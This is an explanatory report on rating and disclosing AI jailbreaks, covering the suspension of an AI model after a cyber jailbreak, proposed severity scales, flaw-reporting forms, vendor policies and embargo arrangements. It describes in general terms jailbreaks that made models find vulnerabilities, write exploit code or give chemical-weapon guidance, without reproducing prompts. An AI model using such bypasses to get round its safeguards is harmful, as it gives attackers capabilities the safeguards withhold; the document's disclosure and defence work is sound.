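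OWASP is developing a numerical alternative, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which had reached version 0.8 by July 2026. It covers data poisoning and misaligned agents as well as prompt attacks, and the project is starting by scoring the main risks of AI agents. It has also adopted elements of SSVC's decision tree. Resilient Cyber favours developing a common scale through AIVSS, though the publication's author is a founding member of the project. The other founding members include people from NIST, CISA, MITRE, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic, so people from several of the organisations that would have to agree on a scale already work together on AIVSS.

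### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The lack of a common scale became a practical problem in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released two models built on the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) recounts that Amazon researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. The US government learned of the researchers' report.

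At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the directive as the first use of export control powers to restrict an AI model.

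The Trump administration and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, which relied largely on unnamed officials, reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem. A source close to Anthropic replied that in its first call, the government gave no details and only asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

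Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same day, called the finding a narrow potential jailbreak. It described the vulnerabilities as minor and already known, and argued that the same standard would halt new releases across the industry. Anthropic later tested other models and reported that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it asked to write the exploit demonstration could do so, including its own small model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

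This is fairly strong evidence against the officials' account if the report Anthropic reviewed covered everything the government knew. But Anthropic said on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence and that it merely believed it had identified the right report. Two weeks later, CNAS still described the severity as contested.

Mythos 5 returned first, although it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore it to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (Fortune, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. In a letter quoted in Expert Insights' *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models*, he cited Anthropic's agreement to detect and address security risks proactively. Fable 5 was back online on 1 July.

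By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests) to block the technique. It succeeds in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. An attacker might still get past it by retrying, but Anthropic says that what gets through is not detailed enough to help.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic concluded that there was no agreed way for developers to decide which jailbreaks to fix first or for governments to decide when to act. It began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners to draft a shared scale and, as Fortune (2026) reported, a common playbook for responding to jailbreaks.

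The early draft published by Anthropic has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A scorer rates the jailbreak on four criteria and adds up the results.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools, including weaker models, can do the same | The output is as good as an expert's, or makes experts much faster |
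| Breadth | The technique works on only one vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is already public |

Capability gain matters most. If it is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 without further scoring, even if anyone can use it. Capability gain is also lower when a model produces many wrong answers that only an expert could tell from the right ones. A jailbreak can score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization, or the reverse, because the first concerns skill in hacking and the second concerns skill in handling AI models.

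The total sets a minimum level, which scorers may raise but not lower. They might raise it if the jailbreak has already revealed a critical vulnerability in widely used software, if no fix is likely soon, or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with other unfixed findings.

The scale deals with two of the gaps in CVSS. It accounts for success rate, by scoring a technique lower if it needs many retries, and for harm to other people's systems, which the first two criteria mainly measure. But the draft covers only cyberattacks, so it can't be used to rate the poison jailbreak either.

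Suppose officials had used the scale on the Amazon report. If Anthropic's tests were right, the capability gain was zero and the jailbreak would have been rated CJS-0. If the technique did unlock Mythos 5's full abilities, it would have scored high on both capability gain and breadth. Officials could not have determined from the scale alone which account was true, but they would have known to test whether other available models could produce the same results.

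### Ratings that change over time

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability that affected widely used software and became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found it before anyone else would have given attackers a great advantage. If a model did the same thing today, the rating would fall to CJS-0, because every scanner already detects the vulnerability and attackers would gain nothing.

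This makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, but it means that ratings can fall when attackers become better off. If a company released a downloadable model that had no safeguards and could find vulnerabilities as well as Fable 5, many jailbreaks of Fable 5 would immediately drop to CJS-0.

Discoverability changes in the other direction, because a secret jailbreak scores zero on this criterion and gets the full score once somebody posts it online. Ending an embargo can therefore raise the level. CVSS separates lasting qualities from changing ones, whereas CJS adds them together. A CJS level should therefore come with its date, its four separate scores and the list of models used for comparison. Without these details, a hospital that reads "CJS-2" cannot tell whether the rating still holds.

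### Other scales for jailbreaks

CNAS proposed a similar test a few days before Anthropic announced its own. The four CNAS criteria are universality, depth, unlocks (how dangerous the resulting content is) and diffusion (how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique). Depth, which has no direct equivalent in CJS, describes whether a jailbreak works for one question, for a whole conversation, or for a long task that an AI agent carries out alone. According to CNAS, the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single-turn conversations with Fable 5 within hours, but took days to extend it to agents. Longer tasks are often more dangerous, so a rating should account for this difference.

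The CNAS criteria also apply beyond cyberattacks, so they could rate the poison jailbreak. CNAS would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on models across the industry and assess it. But CNAS gives no points or formula, so two agencies could weigh the criteria differently.

0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bug bounty programme for AI models, uses a formula to score jailbreaks from 0 to 10. The share of tested vendors affected makes up 25% of the score, the share of tested models affected 15%, the share of forbidden subjects on which the jailbreak works 30%, and how dangerous the outputs are 30%.

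These weights can produce odd rankings. A jailbreak that works on only one of 31 models, from one of five vendors, but covers every subject and gets the maximum for danger scores 10 × (0.25 × 1/5 + 0.15 × 1/31 + 0.3 + 0.3), or about 6.5. A jailbreak that works on every model and subject but produces nothing dangerous scores 7.0. The formula is useful for deciding how many developers to warn, but much less useful for deciding whether to take a model offline. CJS avoids this problem by stopping when the capability gain is zero.

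CVSS works tolerably for the Copilot flaw but fails on the poison jailbreak, and the reverse is true of the jailbreak scales. A common record should therefore name the scale next to each rating and allow ratings from more than one scale. Converting a CJS-3 rating into a CVSS score would produce a number with no clear meaning.

### Who does the scoring

*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) criticises developers for grading jailbreaks of their own models, often by unpublished criteria. A finding that one developer puts in its top category "might barely raise an eyebrow" at another. Developers also have a reason to rate findings as less severe, since they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. Both authors work in AI safety research, and Gleave's organisation tests models for several developers. In his experience,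 the companies listen but dispute the severity.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave support CJS and want similar scales for other catastrophic risks. A published scale would make a suspiciously low rating easier to challenge. However, a developer can get around the rule against lowering a level by giving low scores on the four criteria from the start. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that an independent expert hear appeals and that developers publish how often they overrule the expert.

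The companies are still working on a common scale. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a CVSS-style rating system. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* that the system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of the four CJS criteria. Anthropic did not name OpenAI as a partner when it announced CJS, so the Forum's proposal could bring in a major developer, but the companies would still control the scale used to rate their own models.

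## Writing a flaw report and getting it to everyone affected

Suppose the researcher whose paragraph of odd text bypasses five models' safeguards wants to warn everyone affected. Besides Companies A, B and C, the report needs to reach the developer of the base model that Company B used for its two models, and any other companies that fine-tuned that base model. The researcher can't count on any of them to tell the others.

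While developing FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues heard several times from researchers who mainly wanted to know where to report a flaw. The answer was often several organisations, each with its own form. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic already had reporting forms, and fewer still knew about coordinators such as CERT/CC. In Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws*, Longpre says that people usually either email the developer privately and hear nothing more about the flaw, or post it on social media.

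### Twelve reporting systems

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by developers, security bodies and public databases. The table shows six of them.

| System | Covers | Accepts | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's bug bounty form | OpenAI's products | Vulnerabilities | 4 | 7 | No |
| Google's AI reward programme | Google's products | Vulnerabilities | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
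| CERT/CC | Any system | Vulnerabilities | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| CISA | Any system | Security incidents | 18–20 | 28–45 | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | Any system | All incidents | 15 | 53 | No |
| AI Incident Database | Any system | Hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents | 7 | 19 | Yes |

Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports. Nine have a way to make reports public, and eight have a process for coordinating with other organisations. But Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

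A longer form doesn't always collect more kinds of information. MITRE's 53 fields cover 19 of the kinds that Longpre and colleagues looked for, while the 29 fields in the OECD's framework cover 21. Organisations that receive reports said they need to know whether a flaw is already public, or soon will be, to decide what to handle first, but only the CERT/CC and Google forms include this question.

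The forms also sort problems differently. Google asks for the type of flaw, CISA for the effect on the system, 0DIN for the attacker's tactics and the OECD for the harm to people. The researcher would therefore have to describe the same jailbreak in several ways, and the recipients could not easily match the reports.

These details date from July 2025 to January 2026, so some forms may have changed. The OECD's framework did not accept public submissions, although some countries, including the Netherlands, used it to share information internally.

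### The proposals behind FLARE-AI

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman, Appel and colleagues, 2025) identified three obstacles to fixing AI flaws. AI researchers had no culture of reporting flaws, few companies had programmes to receive reports, and outside testers had no legal protection. Longpre and Appel set out the group's three proposals:

- Outside testers would use a standard flaw report and follow a checklist for good-faith research.
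- Developers would protect responsible researchers and pay bounties for flaws, including those that are not security problems.
- A new Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to everyone affected.

Some members of the group had already tried parts of this approach with hundreds of participants at DEF CON, a hacker conference. The organisers gave participants a description of a model's purpose and limits, and asked for reports with enough tests to be statistically valid. This was stricter evidence than most reporting forms require, and it suits flaws that appear only some of the time. An independent panel settled disputes.

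FLARE-AI turns the first proposal into a working form and takes over some of the routing that the proposed centre would have done.

### Filling in the form

The form starts with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material.

If the reporter answers yes to the third question, FLARE-AI stops the normal submission and tells them which authorities to contact, because possessing or sending such material can be illegal even as evidence. Of the 12 systems surveyed, only the AI Incident Database had guidance on this.

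The other two answers determine which of four types the report is: a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard. The researcher's jailbreak has harmed nobody yet but could help an attacker, so the report is classed as a vulnerability. A CNA might not consider the jailbreak a vulnerability under the CVE rules, but FLARE-AI accepts all flaws, so the researcher doesn't have to settle that question first.

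Six fields are required: a reporter identifier, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact and the date. Contact details are optional, which lets reporters stay anonymous. The researcher's report might look like this:

| Part of the form | Answer |
|---|---|
| Already caused harm? | No |
| Useful to someone with bad intent? | Yes |
| Child sexual abuse material? | No |
| Reporter | The researcher's email address |
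| System | Both models from Company A, both from Company B and one from Company C, with versions |
| Type of flaw | Prompt injection, the OWASP category that includes jailbreaks |
| Description | A paragraph placed before a forbidden request makes the model answer it |
| Impact | Physical harm |
| Date | 3 November 2026 |
| Evidence (optional) | Settings and results for each model, such as 31 successes in 1,000 attempts on Company B's smaller model |
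| Disclosure plans (optional) | Not public yet; the researcher plans to publish after 90 days |

The full form has up to 30 fields, but reporters see only those that fit their earlier answers. For example, someone reporting that a medical chatbot confuses two drugs would not see questions about an attacker's resources. After selecting a product, the reporter sees the company's relevant policies and selects any that the flaw might violate.

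Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations about the flaw report form. Those who report flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive reports wanted more detail. The experts' comments also changed several questions. The form now asks separately about severity for individuals and for society, because a chatbot that flatters its users may do little harm to any one of them but a lot across millions. The label "policy violations" became "potential policy violations" because the original seemed to imply that the reporter had done something wrong.

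The short required list leaves the number of attempts and successes optional, so a valid report can omit the evidence a developer needs to reproduce an intermittent flaw.

A structured form can also contain mistakes. In Longpre and colleagues' sample report, the system field names GPT-3.5-Turbo, but the description is about extracting part of the weights of two other OpenAI models, ada and babbage. A program that sorted reports by the system field would not list this one under ada or babbage.

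### One report, many recipients

FLARE-AI produces the finished report as JSON, a text format that labels each piece of information so software can read it. A second version, in JSON-LD, also links related items, such as a model and its developer's website. A program can therefore find the names of the five models without interpreting the researcher's prose, and suggest whom to notify.

The researcher can download the report and send it privately, or choose recipients from a list of developers, coordinators, government agencies and databases. FLARE-AI preselects likely recipients, and the researcher can change the selection. By default, FLARE-AI keeps no copy of the report on its servers, which makes it a less attractive target for someone looking for unfixed flaws. Developers can also receive full technical details while public databases get only what is safe to publish.

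FLARE-AI can convert reports into formats for other systems, including AVID and CERT/CC, and has fields that match those in CVE Records. Unlike a CVE ID, the unique identifier in the sample report identifies the report, not the flaw. If a hospital in Chengdu reported the same jailbreak the next day, its report would get a different identifier, and somebody would have to notice that both reports describe the same flaw. Security researchers warned Longpre and colleagues that reports with slightly different prompts could flood the system. They suggested detecting duplicates by comparing the meaning of reports instead of looking for exact matches.

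CERT/CC could supply the missing identifier in some cases. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that FLARE-AI connects to VINCE, CERT/CC's system for coordinating disclosure. CERT/CC staff review each report from FLARE-AI and, if it warrants action, contact the affected developers and the companies that build on their models. They can also issue CVE IDs. This would help most with a flaw in shared software. For a jailbreak, CERT/CC would still have to decide whether the CVE rules allow an ID.

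### Adoption since July 2026

FLARE-AI launched on 1 July 2026 as a demonstration. Zhu and colleagues wrote that only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly, and that work on the other connections was continuing. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had advised on the design, a much smaller commitment than acting on the reports. The project does not appear to have published since then how many reports it has delivered or how many led to a repair.

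Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured whether FLARE-AI increases reporting, speeds up decisions or improves coordination. Security researchers used early versions to report real flaws, but those sessions were meant to find problems with the form. The consultation focused on North American and European organisations, which matters because the form covers all "undesirable effects" and countries disagree about what is undesirable. FLARE-AI doesn't format reports for regulators, so a company with a legal duty to report must still do so separately.

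Outside experts liked the idea but saw practical difficulties. In *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (Knight, 2026), Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, which tests AI systems, says such schemes have to manage large numbers of reports, many of them minor, and need the backing of credible organisations. The first problem could get worse if FLARE-AI succeeds, because a form that sends every report to ten organisations will send them the bad ones too.

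A bill in the US Congress could provide the official backing. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) would have the standards agency NIST run a voluntary programme for reporting AI flaws. NIST would build a national database for them or adapt an existing one. The bill's definition of a flaw is almost identical to FLARE-AI's, and Knight reports that members of the FLARE-AI group consulted on it. The bill adds that a flaw need not involve malicious intent or harm, so the drug error would qualify.

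The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously. But none of the AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027. Even if it passes, developers would not have to use the programme, and NIST would have three years to report on the results.

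### What 264 AI vendors accept

A good report is of little use if the company has no way to receive it. In September 2025, Piao and colleagues published a study of the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. They took the vendors from lists by the market research company Gartner, covering nine product categories, and found 168 policy documents.

They sorted the vendors into three groups:

- **Proactive** vendors (46, or 16% by the study's figures, although 46 of 264 is 17%) state which AI problems they accept.
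- **Silent** vendors (115, or 44%) take reports but don't mention AI.
- **Restrictive** vendors (103, or 39%) dismiss reports about AI or have no reporting channel.

The word "restrictive" may be misleading. Since 96 vendors had no channel for any kind of vulnerability, most of this group probably hadn't made a decision about AI. Model providers did better than the rest, with only 8% lacking a channel, compared with 68% of companies selling data science and machine learning platforms. Gartner's lists help companies decide what to buy, so the sample may not represent small open-source projects well.

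Policies that do mention AI accept some problems much more often than others.

| Problem | Share of policies that accept it |
|---|---|
| Model extraction (copying a model by studying its answers) | 90% |
| Adversarial examples (inputs altered to cause mistakes) | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 71% |
| Harmful or unsafe outputs | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 27% |
| Hallucinations | 17% |

Vendors are most open to reports of problems that resemble ordinary security flaws. The researcher with the jailbreak would therefore have a harder time reporting it than someone who had copied part of a model, even if all three companies had good security teams. This matters because most of the real incidents that Piao and colleagues linked to vendors concerned unsafe content.

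### Jailbreak reports and confidentiality agreements

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argued in August 2026 that researchers often have no safe way to report a jailbreak. They found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with specific programmes for reporting jailbreaks. Both pay bounties for jailbreaks that produce help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To take part, a researcher must apply, be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

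These agreements can last indefinitely. Anthropic's agreement bars participants from disclosing jailbreaks, even fixed ones, without the company's consent, and OpenAI's covers all prompts, outputs and findings. If the researcher reports the paragraph to Company A under such an agreement, it may be unclear whether they can warn Companies B and C, whose models have the same flaw. The researcher should therefore read the agreement before submitting anything, and may have to give up the bounty to keep the right to tell others.

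Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that some secrecy is necessary before a flaw is fixed. Under their proposal, an agreement could keep the full prompts and harmful answers secret, but researchers could describe the flaw in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. They could also notify governments and other affected developers. This would protect the most dangerous details while allowing coordinated disclosure, so it is hard to see what further legitimate interest a permanent ban would serve.

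Other companies offer less. xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, excludes problems with models from its bounty programme and tells people to email a safety address instead. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent that address a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on making a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. This one case doesn't show how the company treats every report.

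Google argues that a disclosure programme is the wrong way to handle jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It prefers the feedback functions in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these functions and found a thumbs-down button with a few labels and a form for reporting illegal content. Neither had room to describe a jailbreak that works on many requests or came with any promise that someone would act.

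They also dispute Google's reason, since some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples. Anthropic's experience in June 2026 partly supports them, because it trained a classifier against the Fable 5 technique in less than three weeks. Making a model itself more resistant can take much longer, so Google has a point about permanent repairs. But a company that needs longer to repair a flaw has more reason to want a detailed report early.

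Anthropic now has a more open programme for reporting jailbreaks that unlock Fable 5's cyber abilities. Anyone can submit a finding without signing an NDA, tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. The programme pays nothing and doesn't cover chemical or biological weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the programme to pressure after the US government's action against Fable 5, and want similar channels for other dangers.

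Barton-Cooper and Gleave also propose that an independent clearinghouse for jailbreak reports grade severity, instead of the developers themselves. They suspect that some companies ignore reports because a written record could help someone sue them for negligence. That is plausible, but they offer no direct evidence that it explains xAI's silence. An overloaded or badly organised safety team could also explain it.

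### The UK principles for disclosure programmes

In September 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute published advice for companies that want to invite reports of safeguard bypasses. The Institute's *From bugs to bypasses* describes the advice as an attempt to adapt vulnerability disclosure to AI. Professional Security reports that it covers both bounty and disclosure programmes. The advice draws on the NCSC's existing toolkit for software and the Institute's experience judging a public competition to attack AI agents.

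Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* lists three of the principles.

A programme needs a clear scope so that participants know what counts as success. For example, a company could give participants ten forbidden questions and ask for one method that gets useful answers to at least eight, because a goal like "make the model say something harmful" is too vague.

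Second, before it opens the programme, the company should review its safeguards and deal with the weaknesses it finds. Otherwise it will pay outsiders to find flaws it could have found itself, and its staff will spend their time on duplicate reports.

Third, reports should be easy to track and reproduce. The advice suggests unique IDs and tools for copying and sharing a conversation. A sharing tool could preserve the exact prompt and answer, which is better evidence than a screenshot. The IDs help only within one programme, so Companies A and C could still give the same jailbreak different numbers.

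The NCSC and the Institute warned that sorting and managing reports can take a lot of work, and that a programme doesn't automatically make a model safer. A company needs good basic security before starting one. The two organisations left several questions open, including how to rate a bypass without knowing where a model is in use, and how companies should cooperate on attacks that work across models.

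Some testers have written their own disclosure rules. Transluce, a non-profit that tests AI systems, distinguishes security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws and gives developers advance notice of the vulnerabilities. To count as a vulnerability, a problem must be one that people widely agree is undesirable, that could soon help malicious actors cause harm, and that has a feasible technical fix. Transluce classes universal jailbreaks as vulnerabilities, but most other problems with a model's behaviour as behavioural flaws. With a policy like this, developers know what to expect from the tester even if they have no policy of their own.

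### Legal protection for researchers

Testing a safeguard usually means asking a model for something its developer forbids, which violates the terms of use. A researcher who reports the result therefore also admits to the violation. In ordinary security research, many companies address this problem with a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who follow the rules of the company's reporting programme.

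Piao and colleagues found safe harbour clauses in 67% of the policies that mention AI, but in only 18% of those that don't. The higher figure is encouraging, but it comes from only 48 vendors and doesn't show that the clauses cover jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that if a policy excludes jailbreaks from its security programme, its safe harbour may not apply to them either. A company could remove this doubt by stating that it gives good-faith testing of safeguards the same protection, even if it doesn't pay for the findings.

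US copyright rules include some exemptions for security research on protected systems, but Longpre and colleagues describe these as limited. A company's own promise may not stop it from closing the researcher's account, and it doesn't bind prosecutors or other companies. To test the paragraph on all five models, the researcher would need separate protection from Companies A, B and C, ideally before sending the first forbidden request.

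## Sharing flaws that are too dangerous to publish

The CVE rules forbid a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) to assign a CVE ID to a flaw it intends to keep secret, unless somebody else has published the flaw or probably will (rule 4.2.5). If nobody ever publishes a flaw that already has an ID, the CNA must reject the ID (rule 4.2.4).

Publishing a flaw in ordinary software is most dangerous before a patch is available. The security company Mandiant found that patches came an average of seven days after exploits, according to an August 2026 article in Cybersecurity Dive.

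Some AI flaws stay dangerous much longer. Suppose the researcher's paragraph makes all five models give usable instructions for a chemical weapon. Companies A and C can add a filter, but a reworded version might get past it. Company B can't recall the copies of its models that people have downloaded, so anyone who learns the paragraph can use it on those copies for as long as they exist.

The value of keeping a jailbreak secret depends on how hard it is to rediscover. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques. Keeping one jailbreak secret would barely slow down someone trying to misuse those two models. Secrecy would help much more with a model that has few known jailbreaks.

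### A public number with restricted details

One compromise is to publish the fact that a flaw exists and restrict the instructions for exploiting it. The CVE rules allow this, because a CVE Record doesn't have to include the jailbreak paragraph, and Rule 4.5.2.5 lets a CNA put additional information behind access controls. A CNA that accepted the jailbreak as a vulnerability could therefore publish a record describing "a universal safeguard bypass in Company C's chatbot before 24 November 2026".

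However, a safe description may be too vague. The CVE Program recommends including enough detail to distinguish a vulnerability from similar ones, and if Company C's chatbot had three universal bypasses that month, this description would fit them all. The CNA could add a hash of the paragraph. A second researcher who found exactly the same text could then confirm the match, and nobody could realistically work out the paragraph from the hash. A reworded version would have a different hash, so somebody with access to both texts would still have to compare them.

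During the embargo, the developers can use a reserved CVE ID as a private name for the flaw. If they never plan to publish even an outline of the flaw, they need an ID from another source, such as a clearinghouse (an organisation that collects reports and passes them to those who need them).

### Marking what recipients may pass on

Security teams commonly label sensitive information with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of sharing labels maintained by FIRST, the association that also maintains CVSS. The sender chooses the label, and recipients must ask the sender before sharing the information more widely.

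| Label | Who may see the information | Possible use for the jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| RED | Only the individuals who receive it directly | The weapon instructions that the models produced |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need it | The paragraph itself |
| AMBER | The same people, and clients who need it | A filter that Company B sends to its customers |
| GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public | A warning to AI security teams about this type of attack |
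| CLEAR | Anyone | The public record |

RED would be too strict for the paragraph because the engineer who received it couldn't show it to the colleagues who have to build the filter.

The labels are a convention, so a sender who wants legal protection also needs a contract. They also cover only who may see the information, not how recipients may use it. Company A could obey an AMBER+STRICT label and still use the paragraph to show its sales staff how easily Company C's chatbot fails. The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement addresses this by limiting recipients to listed purposes, such as improving safeguards, testing models and preparing for incidents.

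### Who gets the details

Each additional recipient could leak the details, so the best test for including one is whether it can do something useful with them. The developers of the five models clearly can. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that a clearinghouse notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time. If Company A heard first and added a filter, attackers might work out what the filter blocked and try it on Company C's chatbot.

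Flaws in downloadable models are harder to share safely. The hospital in Zagreb that runs one of Company B's models would benefit from a warning, as would thousands of other operators. Company B doesn't know who most of them are, and telling all of them would amount to publication. The company could send the details to a few large hosting companies and give everyone else a filter without explaining exactly what it blocks.

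Some people who can reduce the harm have no connection to the model. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an open-source biology tool that becomes much better at helping its users design pathogens. Early warning would give governments time to develop countermeasures. For the chemical weapon, an agency could ask suppliers to look out for orders of certain ingredients without showing them the paragraph.

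### How long an embargo lasts without a complete fix

Embargoes on software flaws traditionally lasted a few months, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. An embargo on the jailbreak that lasts until a complete fix exists may never end, but if everything becomes public after 90 days, the developers may be unable to stop somebody from publishing a working method for misusing Company B's models.

Separate dates for the notice and the details would avoid both outcomes. The notice that the flaw exists would come out after 90 days, whether or not every company had dealt with it. The companies and the clearinghouse would review the details regularly, such as every six months, and release them only once they no longer gave an attacker a meaningful advantage, which might never happen for the weapon instructions. If attackers were already using the paragraph, the notice should come out early, because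 secrecy would mainly keep defenders uninformed.

An embargo also has to be short enough for researchers to accept. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that researchers who lose patience may publish anyway, and mention an independent researcher who recently released six Microsoft vulnerabilities. A malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak instead. An agreement with one researcher also doesn't stop another from finding the same jailbreak and posting it.

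### One jailbreak, three audiences

Suppose the researcher reports the paragraph to a clearinghouse on 3 November 2026, and Companies A and C have working filters by 24 November. The 90 days end on 1 February 2027.

| Date | The public | Developers | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 November | Nothing | The paragraph, a reserved ID and the test results for their own models | A summary for the responsible agencies; the paragraph and sample answers for the body that checks the severity |
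| 24 November | Nothing | Examples for training filters, shared by Companies A and C | Results of retests, and a list of models that are still vulnerable |
| 1 February | The ID, affected models and dates, general type of flaw, severity, success rates before and after the filters, and each company's response time | The public record, and continued access to the paragraph | The public record, and continued access to the details |

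The hospital in Zagreb learns about the flaw on 1 February, although Company B may have sent it a filter earlier. The public record should state that downloaded copies without the filter are still vulnerable. Attackers can use this warning to identify which models to target, which is a real drawback. But without it, the hospital might remove the filter because it slowed the system down.

The developers can block the paragraph without seeing each other's weapon instructions. Only the experts who judge whether the instructions would work need to see them, so most recipients should get a redacted version.

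### The existing and proposed arrangements

The table compares six arrangements as of December 2026, except that the status of SAFE is as of August.

| Arrangement | Who runs it | What it covers | Foreign members | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | An industry body | Flaws in AI, threats to AI models, and dangerous capabilities | All six members are US-owned; a trial with other developers is planned | Operating, but with no published figures |
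| AI information sharing and analysis centre | Three US government bodies would set it up | Flaws in AI and attacks that use AI | Undecided; the focus is US infrastructure | No sign of a launch |
| Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) | The Open Secure AI Alliance | Security failures of AI systems, including near misses | The reported principles set no limit by nationality | Draft open for comment |
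| Gold Eagle | US Treasury, CISA and the Department of War | Software flaws found by AI | Unspecified; the focus is US infrastructure | Operating since July 2026, but with no published results |
| Coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities | A US government coordinator | Dangerous capabilities of AI models | Designed around US agencies | Proposed in 2024 |
| Independent jailbreak clearinghouse | A third party, not yet chosen | Jailbreaks | Would notify all affected developers | Proposed in August 2026 |

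The Frontier Model Forum's agreement is the only one of these that developers already use to share jailbreaks. It is voluntary and dates from March 2025. Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI take part, according to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). In its February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Forum reported that members had exchanged vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. It also reported using the agreement to develop test datasets and guidance on prompts that can serve both harmless and dangerous purposes.

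The Forum credits the agreement with concrete improvements in its members' security, but gives no examples or numbers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much members use the channel. Another limitation is that the Forum's members don't include Alibaba, the Chinese company that makes Qwen3. Qwen3 was the easiest model to attack in Dziemian and colleagues' tests, but a member that found a jailbreak affecting it would have to contact Alibaba some other way.

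The US government plans to set up an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) for AI, through which companies would exchange warnings about threats. Existing ISACs each serve an industry, such as health care, so this would be the first for a technology. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 assigned the work to the Department of Homeland Security, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the Office of the National Cyber Director. In February 2026, Nick Andersen of CISA said that a draft memo was going through the agencies and that there was no timeline, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

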